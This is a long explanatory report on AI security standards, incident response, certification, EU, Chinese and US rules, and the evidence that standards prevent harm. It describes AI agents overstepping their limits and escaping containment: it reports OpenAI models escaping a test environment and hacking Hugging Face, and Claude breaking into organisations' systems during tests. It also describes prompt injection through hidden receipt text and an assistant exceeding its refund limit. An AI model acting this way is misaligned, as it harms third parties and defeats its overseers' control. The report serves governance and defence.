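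TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects instead that the practices are written mainly for AI developers, although an agent can harm organisations that don't use it. Such an organisation would experience an ordinary break-in, regardless of why the agent acted. It may learn of the incident months later, after deleting its logs, which organisations typically keep for 90 days. The practices ask developers to notify affected parties, but a victim would need to keep its own records for longer to make full use of a late notice.

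The agencies also ask companies to report control incidents and near-misses voluntarily to centres at NIST and the NSA. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common format covering the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the incident's effects and how the operator contained it. Reports in this format would be more useful than a simple count, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

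### NIST's plan to revise its guidance

NIST also intends to update SP 800-61 for AI. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*. "AI under attack" covers events such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from an AI system's use or failure when nobody has compromised its security.

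The planned revision roughly follows this division. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has not set a deadline for either part.

The NIST report warns that traditional ways of responding to incidents "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Speed is one problem, because participants expected some automated attacks and agent failures to unfold faster than people can react. In the kettle incident, the shop lost $360 to nine refunds in the 15 minutes between the alarm and the employee's decision. If an attacker's program had obtained a refund every two seconds, the shop would have lost $18,000 to 450 refunds in the same time.

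An automatic limit of 20 refunds an hour would have kept that hour's loss to $800. An attacker could trigger the limit on purpose to block other customers' refunds, but those customers would only have to wait for staff. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, and recommend that staff also be able to choose and carry out measures themselves. For the shop, that means letting the payment system stop refunds automatically and having an employee decide when to restart them.

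### Should one team handle both kinds of incident?

Whether the security team has to deal with an event depends partly on which definition the organisation uses. The next table applies four definitions to events at the shop. The entries for CISA's playbook use the working definition that Raunak and Cihon quote from it. That definition covers threats to an AI system, connected systems and their information, but has no clause on breaking policies.

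| Event | Nelson and colleagues | CISA's playbook | CoSAI | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the assistant pay refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A planted backdoor exposes customers' records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The assistant exceeds its refund limit unprompted | Yes, if this breaks a security policy | Only if it endangers a system or its information | Yes | Yes, if significant |
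| The assistant gives a wrong delivery date | No | No | Possibly, as a performance failure | No |

A single team has advantages at the start of an incident. The employee who sees the alarm doesn't know the cause, and the immediate steps are the same for an attack and a malfunction: stopping the refunds, keeping the evidence and finding out who is affected. With two teams, each might assume that the other was handling the incident. A security team also has people on call and practice in handling evidence, which the staff who maintain the model may lack.

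Misuse is also hard to separate from security. McGregor, in a workshop presentation about the AI Incident Database, treats it as a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it isn't supposed to serve. Whether a harmful answer is a security incident or another kind of problem could then depend on whether the company had forbidden it.

However, security staff are poorly placed to deal with many malfunctions. Raunak and Cihon's examples include an AI system that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm, which calls for people who know about mental health. Malfunctions can also be too frequent to treat each one as an incident. If the shop's assistant gave a wrong answer to 2% of its 2,000 daily requests, the team would have 40 new incidents a day and might miss a serious one.

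The security team should probably respond first whenever an AI system exposes data, takes an action it shouldn't or might have been attacked, while other staff handle ordinary wrong answers. Once the cause is known, the security team can keep handling attacks, pass malfunctions to the people who maintain the model, and bring in specialists for cases of serious harm. In a business as small as the shop, one employee may do all of this, so a single plan with separate instructions for each cause would be more useful than two plans. NIST could support that by publishing Part A and Part B together and giving both the same first steps.

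## Who checks that the standards are followed, and when are they compulsory?

A shop without a security team will probably pay other companies to do some of this work. It then needs to know whether those companies are competent, who has checked them, and which rules they have to follow.

### Buying AI and buying security

One company might sell the shop an assistant and run it for the shop, while another might test that assistant for prompt injection or watch its alerts at night. The shop needs different evidence from each. The supplier has to show that it can keep a system secure for years, while the tester has to show that its staff can find flaws in another company's system. The service capability standard in TC260's 2019 plan was for companies that supply AI.

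China now has part of what TC260 wanted. GB/T 45288.3, a recommended national standard from 2025, grades the maturity of a company's large-model services. The grade covers the whole service, so a high grade does not certify that the service is secure. Elsewhere, AI suppliers usually offer an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls.

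The schemes for security companies are older and mostly designed for conventional systems. CREST, an international non-profit body, accredits firms for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with the owner's permission. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approves firms to test government systems. China's GB/T 32914 sets out what cybersecurity service providers should be able to do. Since 2025, EU law has allowed European certification of managed security services, such as monitoring and incident response.

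A firm with such an accreditation can be excellent at breaking into office networks but have never attacked a language model. The shop should ask bidders for examples of AI work. It could also give each bidder a copy of the assistant that still has the student's receipt flaw, and see who finds it.

### Dividing the work between provider and customer

The AI Controls Matrix is a voluntary catalogue of controls in 18 domains, from audit to the security of employees' devices. It has separate guidance for cloud companies, model providers, application providers, customers, and companies that connect models to tools and data. The table shows three controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

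| Control | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | Hire assessors with AI expertise at least once a year and after significant changes | Read the report, look for gaps that affect its own use, and raise concerns |
| Audit management | Keep model documentation, logs, security settings and test results | Ask for evidence of AI-specific controls and record its own settings |
| Remediation | Set deadlines, name the people responsible and test the repair | Track critical findings and check that the repair works for its own systems |

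The customer's share is small enough for the shop to manage. Reading an assessment report might take an afternoon, whereas commissioning one could cost more than the assistant. But a small customer can't make the provider act on a concern, so it should read the report before signing the contract, while it can still choose another provider.

The division also depends on what the shop buys. A shop that rents a finished assistant is a customer, but one that uses its own fine-tuned model is also a model provider and an application provider, so it has to do much of the work in the middle column itself.

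### What a certificate covers

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which it manages its AI, but not the security of its products. A certified company could still sell an assistant that follows instructions hidden in a receipt, provided the company had assessed that risk and its management had accepted it.

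ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. Private certification bodies issue them, and national accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certification bodies that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know. ISO/IEC 27090 is only guidance, so a buyer has reason to doubt any seller that advertises a certificate for it.

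A check against EN 304 223 would be closer to what the shop needs, because many of its provisions concern the AI system itself. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against those provisions, but Wired-Gov described that document in January 2026 as still in development. Without a shared method, assessors are likely to disagree about vague terms such as "well-documented".

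### One audit, from evidence to certificate

Suppose an agency runs AI assistants for 60 shops and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It first defines the scope as "operation of customer-service assistants". The agency also fine-tunes models, but the certificate won't cover that work because the scope leaves it out.

In the first stage, the auditors read the agency's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and internal audit results. They use these to decide whether the agency is ready for the second stage, in which they interview staff and compare the documents with what people do.

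One of the agency's procedures requires a new risk assessment before every model update. An auditor asks for the change log, which lists 40 updates in the past year, and then for the assessments of five of them. Four are in order, but the fifth is dated three weeks after the update.

The auditor records a minor nonconformity, a lapse that doesn't put the whole system in doubt. The agency finds that the employee responsible was on leave, and changes its software to block any update without a risk assessment. The auditor accepts this correction. If the agency had done no risk assessments at all, that would have been a major nonconformity, and the agency would have had to correct it before receiving a certificate.

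Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then reviews the file and decides whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, and the agency needs a full audit to renew it. Auditors also return each year for a shorter check.

The auditors saw only a sample of the updates. If four of the 40 had lacked an assessment, a random sample of five would have missed all four 57% of the time. No one uploaded a receipt with hidden text as a test, because the audit concerned the agency's management. The shop should therefore read the scope and the statement of applicability, confirm that the certification body is accredited, and ask separately for security test results.

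The agency also pays the certification body, so the body has a reason to keep its client happy. Accreditation reduces this problem, as does a rule against a body certifying a management system it recently advised on, but neither removes it.

A yearly audit also goes out of date quickly when models change every few weeks. ETSI (2026) considers audits at a single point in time "no longer sufficient" for such systems, and in January it published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous assessment. Software could easily confirm that the agency has a risk assessment on file for every update, but judging the quality of those assessments is much harder to automate.

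### How a voluntary document becomes binding

The simplest way to make a standard compulsory is to put it in a contract. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, recommends EN 304 223 as a common baseline for supplier requirements and purchasing. If the agency's contract with the shop requires it to meet the standard, failing to do so is a breach of contract. A promise to "comply with EN 304 223" covers only the standard's requirements, so a shop that wants to see test findings, which ETSI recommends but does not require providing, has to write that into the contract.

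Courts can also give a standard legal force when no contract requires it. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what a careful company would do. A company can be negligent even if it follows common practice. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about by radio. Few tug owners had supplied radios, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

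The same judge, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the worked example on controls, the shop's access limit costs far less than the loss it prevents, so leaving it out would look careless. Adding the filter would cost more than it saved, so the shop could reasonably do without it. Judges rarely calculate this so exactly, and here the result would depend on a guess about the attack rate. Still, a calculation the shop wrote down before the leak would help its defence.

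Legislators sometimes reward businesses that follow standards. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against certain claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The frameworks it names are general, so a business that followed only an AI security standard might not qualify for the defence.

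### The European Union: from Article 15 to a standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so a company that sells software for ranking job applications has to comply. The shop's assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk.

Article 15(5) lists the attacks that such a company has to address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of model flaws. The paragraph doesn't specify how much protection is enough. That detail should come from prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*.

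The draft has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of attack, followed by rules on testing and acceptance criteria. These measures fill about 11 pages, and the clause on threats to generative AI at most one. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, so a company could meet the standard and still lose its applicants' data through a badly protected database, although other rules would apply to that.

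After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission reviews whether the text accurately reflects the law and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard has legal effect only after this citation, when authorities begin to presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The company ranking job applications could choose another method, but it would have to show for itself that the method satisfies Article 15. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so it will be close to compulsory in practice.

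The value of the presumption depends on how well the standard's tests work. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that AI is unusually hard to standardise, partly because models behave randomly and depend on their data. An authority that presumes a system is secure because it passed the standard's tests may be relying on a test that misses most backdoors.

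The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, so meeting it doesn't show whether a system resists attack. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further behind. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their members for comment and a vote (the enquiry stage) on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. If the Commission then took three months, as it did with EN 18286, companies would have the finished standard by mid-April 2027.

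To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive. But comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could give companies a presumption of conformity even if a commenter has found a serious gap in it.

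### Later deadlines and self-assessment

The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also cites delays in setting up the national authorities and assessment bodies. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

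Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launched its recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for years, unless replacing the model counted as a significant change. It probably should count, because a new model can respond very differently to the same attack.

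For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before the system goes on sale, without an outside check, and signs a declaration that the authorities can examine later. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, as do many medical devices under their own laws. Each notified body may assess only the types of AI for which a national authority has designated it, and the Omnibus created separate codes for types including generative AI and systems that process images. This is stricter than the general accreditation of security testers, because a body approved for image recognition can't automatically assess a language model.

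Until the harmonised standards are finished, companies that want to prepare have only advice to guide them. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a guide to conformity assessment, but following it creates no legal presumption of conformity.

### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from smart speakers to software that a customer installs. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first date for high-risk systems. A product can fall under both laws, so the EU has tried to spare companies from proving the same thing twice.

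Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet the requirements for such processes, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus added the same rule to the AI Act.

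The third condition means that ordinary security measures may not be enough. A manufacturer that encrypted its data and installed every update but left its model open to data poisoning would struggle to demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply separately. The company generally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both.

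### China: recommended standards that companies can't ignore

Chinese standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and those with "GB/T" are recommended. GB 45438, on labelling AI-generated content, has been mandatory since September 2025, and TC260 is planning a mandatory standard for AI agents. Most of the other AI security standards are recommended, including SAC's safety requirements for generative AI services.

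Recommended standards can still bind companies through the registration process. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it has to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. SAC told companies in an earlier document, TC260-003, to base that assessment on the document's requirements and submit the results. The 2025 standard covers the same topics. A company that ignored it wouldn't break any law on standards, but it would probably have trouble registering, and it couldn't launch its service without doing so.

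The check of 4,000 training items is only a reference method, but a company that wants its application approved has a strong reason to use it and reach the pass rate. The company has less reason to search carefully for backdoors, because the suggested assessment sets no pass rate for them.

Recommended standards also become binding when a law or contract refers to them. In addition, China's standardisation law holds companies to the standards they publicly claim to follow. A shop in China that advertised its assistant as meeting a recommended standard would have to make sure it did.

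### The United States: purchasing and state laws

American federal law doesn't require private companies in general to follow an AI security standard. The government mostly sets requirements through what it buys. Federal agencies have to select their security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and cloud services that hold federal data generally need authorisation through FedRAMP, which uses the same catalogue. NIST's overlays for AI are voluntary guidance, but an agency could make them binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

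Defence suppliers face stricter rules. Their contracts can require an outside assessment of how they protect sensitive government information, and they must report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense within 72 hours. In the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026, Congress told the department to develop a security framework for AI suppliers and build it into its purchasing rules. These requirements can apply to small companies, because a main contractor must pass many of them on to its subcontractors.

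Three states have laws for the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must explain in the framework how they use national and international standards and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. A developer can largely choose its own standards, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for failing to follow its published framework.

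New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company hadn't followed its own framework, which outsiders often can't tell from the published text. As with ISO/IEC 42001, what the audits find will depend on whether auditors test the security measures or only read about them.

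None of these three laws covers the shop, but they matter to it indirectly, because a laboratory that protects its model weights and reports its incidents is a safer supplier.

### How quickly companies have to report

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data: breaches that put people at risk | 72 hours | May 2018 |
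| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: vulnerabilities under attack and severe security incidents | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models: serious incidents | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |
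| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators: more serious incidents | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 1 November 2025 |
| US defence contracts | Contractors: cyber incidents affecting protected information | 72 hours | Already in force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
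| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The deadlines generally start when the organisation learns of the incident, or has good reason to believe that it happened. If the shop discovered at 21:40 on a Saturday that its assistant had leaked the records of European customers, it would have until 21:40 on Tuesday to notify the data protection authority. The kettle refunds exposed nobody's data, so the shop would probably not have to report them under any of these rules.

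A single incident can trigger several deadlines. A company that sells AI software in Europe might have to notify the cybersecurity authorities within a day, the data protection authority within three days, and the AI regulator within 15. The short deadlines leave little time to establish the cause, so the first report should contain only what the company knows, and a later one can correct it. It helps to have a list of the authorities and their contact details ready before an incident.

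### The Commission's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

Incidents involving AI agents in summer 2026 may lead to the first major test of the AI Act's rules for powerful models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* attributes Claude's internet access to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner.

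As of 5 December 2026, the European Commission has not announced formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI. It began sending them requests for information in October, after consulting its panel of scientific experts, and received the latest replies on 24 November. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests and said officials were assessing the replies.

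The main legal question is whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies here. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

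The official's reading is awkward because a company would find out only after a test had gone wrong that the law covered it. Article 55 also supports the Commission's case. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use, and that duty would mean little if it never applied to models in testing. The lawyers can reply that the duty covers only models already on the market, including their further development, so a court may have to decide.

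If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The code is voluntary, but the Commission could compare what the companies promised with what they did.

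## Is there evidence that following the standards prevents harm?

Auditors and regulators can check whether a company does what a standard requires, but the company might comply fully and still suffer as many attacks as before. To find out whether a standard prevents harm, researchers would have to compare incidents at organisations that follow it with those at similar organisations that don't. Nobody seems to have published such a study for an AI security standard, which is unsurprising because EN 304 223 has been a European standard for only a year. Researchers have more evidence on how many organisations adopt security standards, and on whether the AI documents cover known attacks. The best evidence on incidents comes from general security schemes.

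### How many organisations take part

Britain has good figures on adoption, partly because its government promotes a certificate called Cyber Essentials. The certificate requires five basic measures: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. An organisation assesses itself, and an outside body reviews its answers. A "Plus" version adds independent testing.

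In the 2024 wave of the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, 45% of medium-sized and large businesses held a Cyber Essentials or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and 15% held ISO/IEC 27001. Small firms rarely join Cyber Essentials. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* counts just over 31,000 certified organisations in February 2024, out of more than five million eligible. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) puts certification at 31% among large private businesses and 0.2% among those with fewer than ten staff.

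In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of certificate holders said their main reason for joining was that government contracts required it. Adoption figures therefore partly reflect what buyers demand and can't show whether the certificate works. AI-specific practices, such as signing a whole model release, still seem rare on public sites.

### Do the documents cover known attacks?

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the security gaps in three AI governance documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI; and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

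Five researchers read the documents line by line and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if someone followed it as written. They rated the probability of each problem from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the serious ones, and those concerns were kept only if at least three of the experts supported them. Many of the 136 concerns are about vague or optional wording. For example, NIST's document refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO suggests mapping where data goes but doesn't require it.

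The study's main result is that NIST leaves 69% of the identified risks "unaddressed", ALTAI 75% and the ICO 80%. But these percentages are meant to be the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. A document with fifty serious concerns out of a hundred would therefore score 50%, which is better than the 80% for a document with eight serious concerns out of ten. The formula also doesn't account for whether another provision, or an organisation's ordinary security, deals with the same problem.

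The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published "gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

By the counts, the three documents are almost level. For NIST, the paper's discussion gives yet another figure, 56%.

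Two of the other scores depend more on how the researchers sorted the concerns than on security. One is the average share of the total risk that comes from each root cause, such as an "under-defined process". Because the shares always add up to 1, the average is 1 divided by the number of causes. That gives 0.25 for NIST and the ICO, whose concerns fall under four causes, and 0.33 for ALTAI, whose concerns fall under three. Madhavan and colleagues treat ALTAI's 0.33 as a sign of greater weakness. The other score, for exposure to attack, rises when most concerns have the same cause. ALTAI's is the highest, at 0.51, because the researchers put 19 of its 28 concerns under one cause.

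The study is still useful as a list of vague passages, and the researchers agreed closely on which passages were a problem. But they assessed only the documents' wording and did not test attacks on AI systems whose owners had followed them. Madhavan and colleagues also acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were written for purposes other than security, so gaps in them are weak evidence about a security standard such as EN 304 223.

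*From Models to Services* (November 2026) checks seven groups of frameworks and regulations against security goals for rented AI models. None of them requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request or whether the number of tokens on the bill is correct. Some services have run a different model from the one they advertised. If the shop rented its model from a provider that followed all of these frameworks, it still might not know whether it was getting the model it had tested.

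ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*. IsecT criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The limited coverage of accidents is reasonable in a document about attacks, since ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risks more broadly. The gap on insiders matters more because employees can also attack a system, for example by poisoning its training data.

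### Fewer insurance claims

In 2022, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims than organisations that had the same cyber insurance policy but no certificate, according to National Cyber Security Centre figures cited by Pye Tait. Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* gives a later figure of 92%, citing the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. A UK government minister said in 2024 that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

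The figure doesn't prove that the certificate prevents claims, because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, careless firms have a 10% chance, and the certificate makes no difference to either. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified ones are, then 1.9% of certified firms and 9.1% of uncertified firms would make a claim. Certified firms would make 79% fewer claims, almost exactly the 2022 result, even though the certificate had prevented none.

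Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference, though. With these claim rates, it could produce a gap of at most 90%, and only if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless. For selection alone to explain the 92% gap, careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones. The five measures probably prevent some claims, but the figures can't show how many. Claims are also an imperfect count of incidents, because a firm may not claim for a small loss. Anne W gives neither the number of policies nor the size of the losses.

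Pye Tait's evaluation compared 606 current or former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It asked about opinions and practices rather than measuring the effect on the number of attacks, because attacks can be infrequent and victims may not disclose them. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the measures protected them against common threats, but the uncertified organisations were similarly confident about their own security, probably because they were overconfident, according to Pye Tait. Pye Tait also warns that it is extremely difficult to fully determine causality and that certified organisations may have been more security-minded from the start.

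Pye Tait's survey offers little support for the minister's further claim that organisations have fewer incidents involving suppliers if they require those suppliers to be certified. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed a reduction in these incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, while 57% found it too difficult to judge.

### Evidence on particular measures

The evidence is better for some of the measures than for the certificate. Pye Tait cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five measures dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Without the measures, none were dealt with. *A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024), which brings together studies of many measures, consistently gives first place to managing the systems that attackers can reach and second place to fast patching. Both are close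 to what Cyber Essentials requires.

*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), which uses a Canadian business survey, found that no individual measure, such as malware protection or access control, significantly predicted whether a firm had an incident. A firm's size and industry mattered most. But this result may understate how useful protective measures are, because many organisations improve their security only after an attack, as IET (2026) notes in its account of the British government's survey, and firms with better monitoring may notice more attacks.

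Evidence from ordinary security applies to only part of an AI system. Fast patching and account controls would help protect the server that runs the shop's assistant. None of the five measures would stop the model from following instructions hidden in a receipt, although good control over the assistant's own account would limit the damage.

### What is known about ISO/IEC 27001

*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 public announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification and finds that the companies' share prices rose by more than normal market movements would explain. Investors may have expected fewer breaches, or just more sales to customers who insist on a certificate, so the study can't show that certified companies had fewer incidents.

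Certification also doesn't guarantee that an organisation has all the basic security controls in place. Pye Tait found 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical requirements. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 55%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of SolarWinds, an American software company. Attackers tampered with its software build system and used its updates to reach its customers. SolarWinds held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate throughout. A single case can't show whether certified companies fail less often than others, but it is a good reason not to treat the certificate as proof of security.

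### Are standards too slow?

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. ISO/IEC (2025) issued a draft for public comment in April 2025. A final draft followed in early 2026, and the standard came out on 14 October 2026, according to its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2026). During those four years, companies went from trying out chatbots to using agents that can spend money and change records.

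In a blog post on the standard, IsecT complains about this pace but defends the people who wrote it. An ISO standard takes about three years or more to prepare and agree, while AI risks and controls keep changing. ISO can improve a standard in later editions. ETSI produced EN 304 223 much faster, but it started from a finished British code.

How much the delay matters depends on the advice. Limiting an assistant's permissions was sensible in 2022 and still is, whereas a list of attack techniques can go out of date within months. An organisation can use a rarely updated standard for its procedures and a frequently updated catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS for current attack techniques.

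### Too vague or too specific?

Many standards call for "appropriate" measures without saying what is appropriate. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises the main frameworks for telling organisations to assess risks but not how. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as highly dependent on the assessor, but the paper also promotes an alternative based on fixed rules.

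*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of how abstract a standard can be. The standard doesn't mention hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The closest control requires organisations to define and document how they verify and validate their systems, without further guidance. A company could meet it with a thorough test for false answers or a much weaker one.

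The usual defence of general wording is that one standard has to suit both a bank and a kitchen shop. The shop couldn't afford outside security testing every month, while a bank that changed its model every week might need testing more often. Detailed rules also go out of date sooner. Participants in NIST's January 2026 workshop on the Cyber AI Profile asked the agency not to make the guidelines too specific, because the technology is changing so quickly.

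The participants nevertheless wanted more practical help, including more examples involving agents, worked use cases, and a version that users could filter and software could read. They also had trouble testing AI systems and found it unclear who is accountable for security outcomes. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists the Profile's stability over time and specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes.

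NIST could satisfy both wishes by keeping the general outcomes in the main document and putting the examples in a companion that it updates more often. Commenters on the draft suggested that it might be worth agreeing on minimum standards for monitoring data, configuration records, agents' permissions and the tests a system must pass after recovery, according to the NIST essay that summarises the comments. The companion could include these minimums, which an auditor could check much more easily than whether a measure is "appropriate".

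The comments and the workshop are good evidence of what users find hard to apply, but they can't show whether the Profile prevents attacks. People who take part in such consultations also probably know more about security than the average shop owner.

### The cost of overlap

Companies often have to follow several frameworks that largely overlap. NIST reported that participants at its April 2025 workshop asked for less redundancy between frameworks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) tries to combine ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act into a single scheme.

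Answering overlapping security questions can take suppliers a lot of time. Suppose an agency runs assistants for 60 shops, and each shop sends it a different form with 100 security questions. At five minutes a question, the agency would spend 500 hours on the answers, much of it rewording the same facts.

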